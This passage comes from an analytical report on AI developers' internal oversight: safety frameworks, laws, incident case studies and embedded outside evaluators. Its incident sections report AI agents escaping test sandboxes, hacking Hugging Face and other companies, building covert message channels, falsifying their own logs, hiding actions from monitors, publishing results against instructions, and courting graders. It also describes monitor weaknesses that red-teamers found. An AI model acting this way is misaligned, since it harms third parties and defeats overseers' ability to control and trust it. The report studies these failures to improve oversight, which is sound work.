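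They also acknowledge a more basic limit, that documented commitments may not match practice. They scored only the presence of commitments, not their quality. Larkfield could raise its score by adding a paragraph about internal audit without ever hiring an auditor, while a careful developer that wrote little down would score badly. Because a developer can hardly be held to a rule it never wrote, the ratings are most useful for finding missing commitments.

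### Reviewing compliance

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers have an internal audit function, which would check whether the other controls work and report to the board. Larkfield's auditors could discover that nobody was reading L4's queue before a customer complained. Because the auditors would still be employees, they would need protection from the executives whose work they examined.

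Anthropic also plans to commission a roughly annual third-party review of its compliance with the policy's main procedural commitments. The review explicitly excludes substantive outcomes. At Larkfield, such a reviewer could confirm that the team ran the prescribed tests, the advisory group received the report and the chief executive signed on time. L4 would pass even if attackers had learned to evade its filter. The review could still help detect the kind of symbolic compliance that researchers found in Copenhagen's operating theatres, if the reviewer checked the records against other evidence.

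Anthropic's policy separately provides for external review of its Risk Reports. The reviewers assess whether the reasoning is sound, whether they agree with the reports' main claims, and whether the company was right to withhold information from the public. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisations shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for revenue. The company selects them with the trust's approval, so it has less control over them than the polluting plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

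This review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Company officials therefore largely control whether the requirement applies, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. A simpler rule would require a review of every report.

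Anthropic has done more than the minimum required of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of the August Risk Report before Anthropic declared the threshold met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

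Employees provide another check. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and sends the board quarterly updates on the reports. In July 2026, it narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. The other staff with regular clearance still get a lightly redacted version. The change makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice when a report doesn't match what they see at work.

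### What laws add

California's SB 53 comes closest to making a safety framework binding on the company that wrote it. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment, and the authorities can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a framework says a developer "may consider" a pause, it would be hard to prove that the developer broke it.

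The fine alone might also be too small to deter Larkfield from breaching the framework. If L4 earned the company $2 million a day, launching one day early would bring in more than the maximum fine for a single violation, though lawsuits, bad publicity and further violations could make the breach much more expensive.

A law that punishes developers for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI does so in its governance framework. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a company could meet California's requirement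 to describe its approach to internal use without promising any particular safeguard.

California mainly checks whether developers follow their own frameworks, while the EU also checks whether those frameworks are adequate. Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. They must then give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria for risk management. GovAI counts New York's RAISE Act among the laws that developers' frameworks helped to shape. That act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

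The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It includes provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Companies that signed may find it embarrassing to drop these checks, but the accord doesn't give a regulator the power to impose them.

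Anthropic expects that third parties with authority over all the leading developers could best implement its industry-wide recommendations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly AI systems can improve their successors. A common rule would remove much of the competitive reason to abandon a pledge to pause, at least among the developers it covers.

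Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times reports that his own company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it later.

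## What incidents at AI developers show about their procedures

After an incident, outsiders can compare a developer's rules with what its staff did. Staff may have skipped a rule, or followed it and misjudged the evidence it produced. The company may have had no rule for the situation, or everyone may have followed a sensible rule that couldn't detect the problem. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If Larkfield's team skipped a test, the company needs someone to check for skipped tests, or a system that blocks release until the test is run. If no rule covered L4's unattended feature, a compliance audit would find nothing wrong.

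### Skipped approvals and overruled doubts

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In 2024 the New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later. Although a later approval completes the records, it can't protect people who have already used the model.

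In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said someone had bypassed its review process for such changes. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. This time xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours rather than an employee evading review, so stricter controls on unauthorised changes had done little to prevent the second incident.

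Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. By the company's account, the automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update, users complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and the company began to withdraw it three days after the launch. OpenAI said it had been a mistake to launch the update, and that it would in future let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

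The testers were doing ongoing oversight, and they were right. They were overruled because test scores had a fixed weight in the decision and their doubts did not. A rule requiring executives to answer such doubts in writing might have helped the testers more than another round of testing.

### A model that staff had to pause

Tests also missed the problem in a later case at OpenAI, but that case ended better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored that use. Staff then saw behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. They once told the model to post its results only in an internal channel, but it published them on a public website. It had worked for an hour to get past a restriction where earlier models had given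 up.

OpenAI quickly took down the results the model had published, but other people had already seen them and went on to use the method in their own work. The disclosure could not be undone. It was harmless because the results concerned a public contest to train a small model efficiently, but it would have been serious if the model had published a customer's data.

OpenAI paused the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions rather than single actions. When staff replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and did no damage. A reviewer who rates severity by outcome would call that minor, even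 though a similar command might succeed next time.

OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so testing has to come with close monitoring and the ability to pause. This is a developer's own argument that standing procedures cannot fully replace ongoing oversight. The conclusion suits a company that prefers to learn by releasing models gradually, but the facts support it in this case. A release gate based on the old tests would have allowed the model's release, and the pause depended on people who were watching its use.

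### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, so that the results would show their full abilities, and OpenAI relied on isolated computers to contain them. Over several weeks, AI agents found unintended ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Some then searched other companies' systems for help with the test. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

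The company had several chances to stop this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using the message system and found that some had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline, repaired the known weaknesses and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.
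- On 8 July, AI agents reached the internet again and rebuilt their message system. No one at OpenAI connected the activity to an attack until 20 July.

Hugging Face had meanwhile detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and it announced on 16 July that an AI agent of unknown origin was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

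OpenAI's accounts describe gaps and misjudgements, not broken rules. The largest gap was in monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding work with AI agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The evaluations also lacked the safeguards built for customers, since a model that would never be released to customers had not had to meet the requirements for release. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

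The misjudgements are harder to blame on a missing procedure. On 27 June a tool worked, and people investigated and correctly identified what was producing the activity, so there was ongoing oversight, but it failed. In July, people put effort into the response, but those leading it hadn't understood what the messages between AI agents meant, so they repaired a damaged service and restarted the tests that had damaged it. According to OpenAI's technical report, such behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. A team trained to restore a broken service will tend to consider its job finished once the service is running again.

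OpenAI has since written rules for its responders that set out who must hear about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This moves the burden of proof from those who want to stop a test, where it lay in June, to those who want to continue it, as McCubbins and colleagues describe for drugs and chemicals. Responders still have to use judgment, but if they remain unsure, they should stop the test.

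OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this may be optimistic. The company tuned the monitors it used in its investigation with knowledge of what had happened. If its current monitors benefited from that tuning, they would perform better on this incident than on the next one. Staff also let the test continue after an alert two weeks before the breach, so another alert on 10 July would have helped only if they had responded differently.

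The technical report calls the incident an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew AI agents away from their goals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), however, treats the same report as evidence that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The second reading seems closer to the facts, because each of these factors was visible somewhere in the company, although nobody had connected them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, the company had already paused another model for being too persistent, and a team had seen the messages in May.

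OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

### Test environments that nobody had verified

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations. The tests belonged to an outside partner, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models with internet access, although their instructions stated that they had none.

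A rule required the environment to be sealed, but there was no effective check of the seal before each test. Both companies relied on a description of the environment that neither had checked, much as Boeing's inspector relied on signatures without looking at the aircraft. The false description also made matters worse, because models whose instructions described a simulation tended to treat real companies as part of it. One of these models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's automatic checks removed it about an hour later. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access", so that the instruction still applies if the seal fails.

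On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed operational security and two alignment problems: a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better isolation would be enough if the models had made an honest mistake, but a model that ignores signs that its target is real needs other controls in case the isolation fails.

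In the same post, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. From April it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it was monitoring its staff's use of AI agents. But "what this work missed was evaluations", according to the post, above all those run by third parties. For most of them, Anthropic had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

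Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. She would have needed to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance. A sample audit can show that a deployment team often skips a step, but it will usually miss a failure that happens once in 20,000 runs, however severe.

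Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, that even the full search missed because it overlooked a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, so preparing to show records to an outsider led to the discovery before the outsider had read anything. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

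Axios reports that Meta, too, said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing before deployment. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists the Gemini case among the year's losses of control. When several competitors make the same kind of mistake within months, carelessness in one team is an unlikely explanation. They probably all assumed that a test is safe because nothing inside it is real.

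### Rules with a gap in them

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed milder cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. In July, a Claude model doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited certain actions, such as creating accounts, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

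Corrao and colleagues would call these instructions an incomplete contract. They listed only the harmful actions their writer had thought of, and the model found one that wasn't on the list. In another test, a model was clearly told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form anyway, apparently because it expected a further confirmation page. A more detailed list would have helped in the Philadelphia case but not in that test.

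Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This replaces a list of forbidden actions with a technical barrier, which is easier to enforce. Anthropic will have to keep checking that the barrier is in place, since the July incidents began with everyone wrongly believing that one was. The company will also learn less from the tests about how its models behave on real websites.

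### Who noticed, and who heard about it

The people who caught these problems often weren't responsible for finding them. Users noticed Grok's and GPT-4o's behaviour. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. Anthropic found its first three break-ins because a competitor had disclosed one, and the organisations Anthropic could contact hadn't detected anything. Of the cases described so far, only the pause of OpenAI's long-running model clearly began with the developer's routine monitoring.

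The incidents took anywhere from hours to months to detect. OpenAI took nine days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face to link it to its own models. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. The false tip reached the police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

Telling the victims takes more time after detection, and depends more on the company's choices than detection does. Anthropic identified its first three break-ins by 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July, but still hadn't reached one of them when it published its report. It informed the Philadelphia police about a week after discovering the tip. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", though most of that delay was in detection. The police's own system had marked the message as spam, which limited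 the harm. The department said it was no less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide.

OpenAI has also faced complaints about notification. Pistillo and colleagues cite a BBC report that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website, and a Fortune report that other OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board. According to Fortune, the company "stayed quiet about it for weeks".

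Larkfield could settle part of this in advance with a rule that when it discovers L4 has entered someone's systems, it must tell them within 72 hours. The deadline would prevent weeks of internal debate about embarrassment and liability. But it would not shorten the months before discovery, and it might give staff a reason not to look hard for intrusions.

### More alarms and few readers

Most measures that followed these incidents are automatic, such as OpenAI's closer monitoring of models that can use tools. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

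An automatic block works without anyone present, but an alert has to reach someone with time to deal with it. Using figures from Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues report that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the rest. Most flags may be trivial, but the arrangement looks uncomfortably like L4's unread queue. The same paper notes that people still make the final decisions about releases. However, they increasingly base those decisions on evidence that software has selected.

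OpenAI is working on a system that would stop a test if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. Larkfield's queue needed a similar default, so that work would stop when nobody was overseeing it.

Human reviewers can also weaken an automatic check by dismissing its warnings. In April, before any of the break-ins came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments because it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. But reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, using a standing procedure to restrain the overseers, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute rule.

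*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could evade the developers' controls partly because those controls had received no meaningful independent scrutiny. On this view, a company that repairs its own monitors after each incident will keep missing whatever its staff take for granted. The incidents fit this argument, since the developers all overlooked their test environments. But outsiders can share the staff's assumptions. Anthropic ran its misconfigured tests with an outside partner that hadn't noticed the open connection either.

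### Decisions to hold back

Some procedures did work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The company delayed Astra's release and applied its strictest controls to work on the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that a significant number of tasks stayed paused until staff could move them to safer environments. When OpenAI released Astra, it restricted access to the model's cyber capabilities. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

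A threshold written long before Astra existed had some influence on these decisions because it gave staff a recognised reason to slow down, but it was not the only influence. OpenAI said that both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards urgent. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and other states had asked the company to preserve documents, so executives risked far more by releasing a dangerous model then than they would have without that scrutiny.

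To separate the effect of internal rules from that of outside scrutiny, we would need a case in which a developer held back a model while nobody outside was paying attention. Anthropic's behaviour in February comes fairly close. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, a sign that it was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point. No public incident forced them to do this, but no fixed threshold required it either, and they acted because people were looking at what the model wrote.

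The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Rule in place | What happened to the rule | Who noticed | What the company added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Approval by a joint safety board | Skipped | A former employee made it public | Approval after the fact |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Tests before launch | Followed, but executives misjudged the testers' doubts | Users | Concerns about behaviour can block a launch |
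| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Review of every change | Circumvented | Users | Published instructions, a stricter lock, constant monitoring |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Tests before internal use | Followed, but the tests missed the problem | Staff monitoring its use | New tests and a monitor for whole sessions |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Isolated test computers | Monitoring missing, warnings misjudged | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Wider monitoring, and a pause when in doubt |
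| Anthropic's break-ins, 2026 | Sealed test environments | Verification missing | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Checks before each test, automatic blocks |
| False police tip, 2026 | A list of forbidden actions | Gap in the list | Anthropic, after 72 days | No live internet in internal tests |
| Astra, 2026 | A threshold for cyber capability | Held, under outside pressure | OpenAI's staff | Stricter controls and restricted access |

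Staff clearly skipped or evaded a rule in only two of the eight cases, both from before 2026. An auditor checking whether staff had followed the written procedures would have found those two and could have passed most of the others.

### Incidents that nobody has reported

These cases are not a fair sample. Nearly all the details come from the companies, which choose what to investigate and how to describe it. OpenAI's technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and when it was published, the company was still separately reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which matter most for judging oversight, are therefore among the least explained. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* mentions an expert interviewed by Reuters who suspects that leading developers have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

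Counting incidents can also penalise honest reporting. Anthropic's list grew partly because the company kept widening its search, and a developer that read only a small sample of its records would look safer. Similarly, Larkfield's reported incidents could rise after a new review even if its team had become more careful.

Nobody knows how many releases went well, either. Developers don't publish how many internal deployments, updates and test runs they carry out, so a failure rate can't be calculated. Eight bad releases would be alarming out of 40 but respectable out of 800. Gates may also have stopped many dangerous releases without anyone mentioning it, because launches that don't happen seldom make news.

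Most of the cases from 2026 also took place in tests or internal use, where the developers had deliberately removed the protections that customers' versions have, so they are weaker evidence about the teams that release models to the public. Larkfield's riskiest period might be the weeks before launch, when L4 can already attack a network but its filter doesn't exist yet.

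## What outside assessors found, and how much oversight can see

In 2026, a few independent evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they could attack the monitoring systems and read internal records instead of relying only on the companies' accounts. The teams were small and the early ones stayed only days or weeks, but they produced the first outside evidence on how well these developers monitor their own work.

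### A tester who played the hostile model

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to the podcast host Wiblin, the employee imagined he was an evil Claude trying to launch a "rogue AI deployment", in which an AI system runs inside the company but outside its control.

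He found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe one in which changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an internal AI agent's traffic, so monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. L4's unattended feature opened a similar gap at Larkfield. An evaluator who tested only the model would have missed it, and so would an analyst who read every alert, because traffic that a monitor doesn't examine produces no alerts.

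The exercise can't show how many weaknesses remained, or whether any AI agent had ever used one. It was part of METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic worked closely with METR. We can infer little about other companies from the cooperation of these four. Wiblin describes the report as the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, cites it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model.

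### Two teams at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers were accompanied on site by OpenAI staff and worked on company devices that never left the building. They found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and that OpenAI's coding agents might be able to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

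OpenAI told the assessors that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. They had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses they found by the time the public heard about them in October, but the expansion may have introduced others.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a separate team investigated the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to examine. If they had split up the transcripts and done nothing but read them for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each. They delegated much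 of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited the team back to clear up questions about the data and to give it a more complete set of transcripts. The return visits helped. Until the third visit, the team had thought that a term in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, when it was the name of an AI agent that had organised much of the work.

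The AI agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, some commands appeared as different ones. This matters for any reviewer who relies on logs, though all the falsification the team saw was small in scale. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI agents as carefully as their most critical security systems.

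OpenAI set the dates the team could examine, and the scope excluded the company's own investigation and repair plans. According to Charnock and colleagues, the team also couldn't question the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The team could therefore say a lot about what the AI agents did and why, but little about whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner, which matters more for judging a deployment team. The news site The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

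### Visiting or staying

Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments should be continuous, because a developer's models, tools and permissions keep changing. A permanent team could follow up new concerns and test whether a repair still works. They accept periodic visits only as an interim measure, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

Suppose a gap opens in Larkfield's monitoring at a random point in the year, and assessors always find it when they visit. With one visit a year, the gap stays open for six months on average. With four evenly spaced visits, it stays open for about six and a half weeks. A permanent team that needs two weeks to find the gap would be faster than either schedule, and Larkfield couldn't tidy up in advance.

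Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine slow-moving things like governance in depth from time to time, review major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when one of them failed. For example, a favourable finding on L4's monitor would have lapsed when the product staff added a feature that bypassed the monitor. That would protect Larkfield only if something detected the new feature, so automatic expiry also requires a reliable way to detect when a condition has failed.

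In continuous assessment, assessors and the staff they assess become colleagues after sharing an office for a year. Tirole's work on collusion gives a reason to move the assessors on before the two groups begin to protect one another. A developer could keep the team in place permanently and replace its members on a schedule, but the team would lose some of the knowledge that makes a resident team useful.

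### Secrecy, legal risk and expense

Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can go straight to a competitor.

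Legal risk is harder to remove. Evaluators may find something that embarrasses the company, and a court may order them to hand over their records. A federal court made Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle such orders and letting developers correct factual errors. But they accept that developers will have to bear much of the risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything damaging wouldn't reassure anyone.

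They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication. This would make it easier to recruit developers, but it could bias the published evidence. If ten developers host assessments and the three with bad results withdraw, the public will read seven favourable reports and may conclude that the industry has few problems.

To host an outside evaluator, a developer has to provide vetting, equipment, workspace and staff time, though it already does most of this for new employees. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs, but they haven't measured either. The six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is probably small compared with the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that OpenAI attributed to the attack.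 A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger constraint than money, because few organisations can do this work and an evaluator who spends a year inside one developer isn't testing anyone else's models.

### What the companies promised and what they have begun

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

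Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to apply what it learns at one company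 to another.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. These partnerships are at an earlier stage and come with less access. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a further test of its monitors will follow. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers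 find and correct problems during training.

Critics don't think this fulfils Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and they have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An engineer at Larkfield who had noticed the unread queue might keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

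The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that their access falls short of the pledge. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Assessment | People | Length | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | Three weeks | Public account, with sensitive details removed |
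| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | 2 | Three weeks | Broad summary only; the assessors couldn't disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July–August | 3 | Six days | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | Ongoing | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | 6 | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |

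Outside assessors' teams have grown and their terms have improved, but results will take longer. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October and November. At the end of November, the assessors at OpenAI had barely started, and the public knew their terms and plans but not their findings.

### One transcript in a million

Even a resident team sees only a little of what happens inside a developer, and so do the developer's own staff. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, estimated how little. The 100,000 or so transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week, of which people read about 50, make up only one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week:

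100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million

Reading 50 transcripts therefore covers at most one in a million, or 0.0001%. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of AI agents' internal coding sessions at OpenAI went on to further review.

Apollo inferred these shares from figures that the companies published voluntarily, each using its own measures. "Escalated for review" at OpenAI may not mean the same as "read by a person" at Anthropic, so the percentages don't show which company is more careful. They also leave out the attention engineers give AI agents during ordinary work. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so somebody is often there. But the companies have acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

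Hiring more readers wouldn't close the gap. At ten minutes per transcript, one person can read about 50 a day. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time readers, and reading 50 million transcripts would take over 200,000. Even that many readers would keep up only if the AI agents stopped getting faster.

### The rule that picks the fifty

At this scale, standing procedures determine what overseers can see. A monitor selects what to flag, and automated filters select which flags reach a person, both following rules that someone set earlier.

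Suppose Larkfield's AI agents produce a million transcripts a week, of which 20 contain serious misconduct. The monitor flags 1,000 transcripts, including 15 of the 20, and analysts have time to read 50. If they pick 50 flagged transcripts at random, they will find at least one serious case in just over half of weeks, but on average they will miss more than 14 of the 15. If a good filter puts the worst cases at the top of the list, they could find all 15 by reading the same number of transcripts.

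They still won't see the five cases the monitor missed. If they read 50 unflagged transcripts a week instead of the flagged ones, they could expect to find one of these cases about every 77 years. Larkfield would do better to test the monitor by planting 100 examples of misconduct and counting how many reach the analysts. METR's tester did something similar at Anthropic when he tried to get past the monitors. But this method measures only the kinds of misconduct the tester thinks of.

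A rule can also make oversight look better than it is. If Larkfield raises the monitor's threshold so that it flags 500 transcripts instead of 1,000, the 50 transcripts that analysts read will make up 10% of flags instead of 5%. A board that tracked this percentage would see an improvement even if the monitor had started to miss more.

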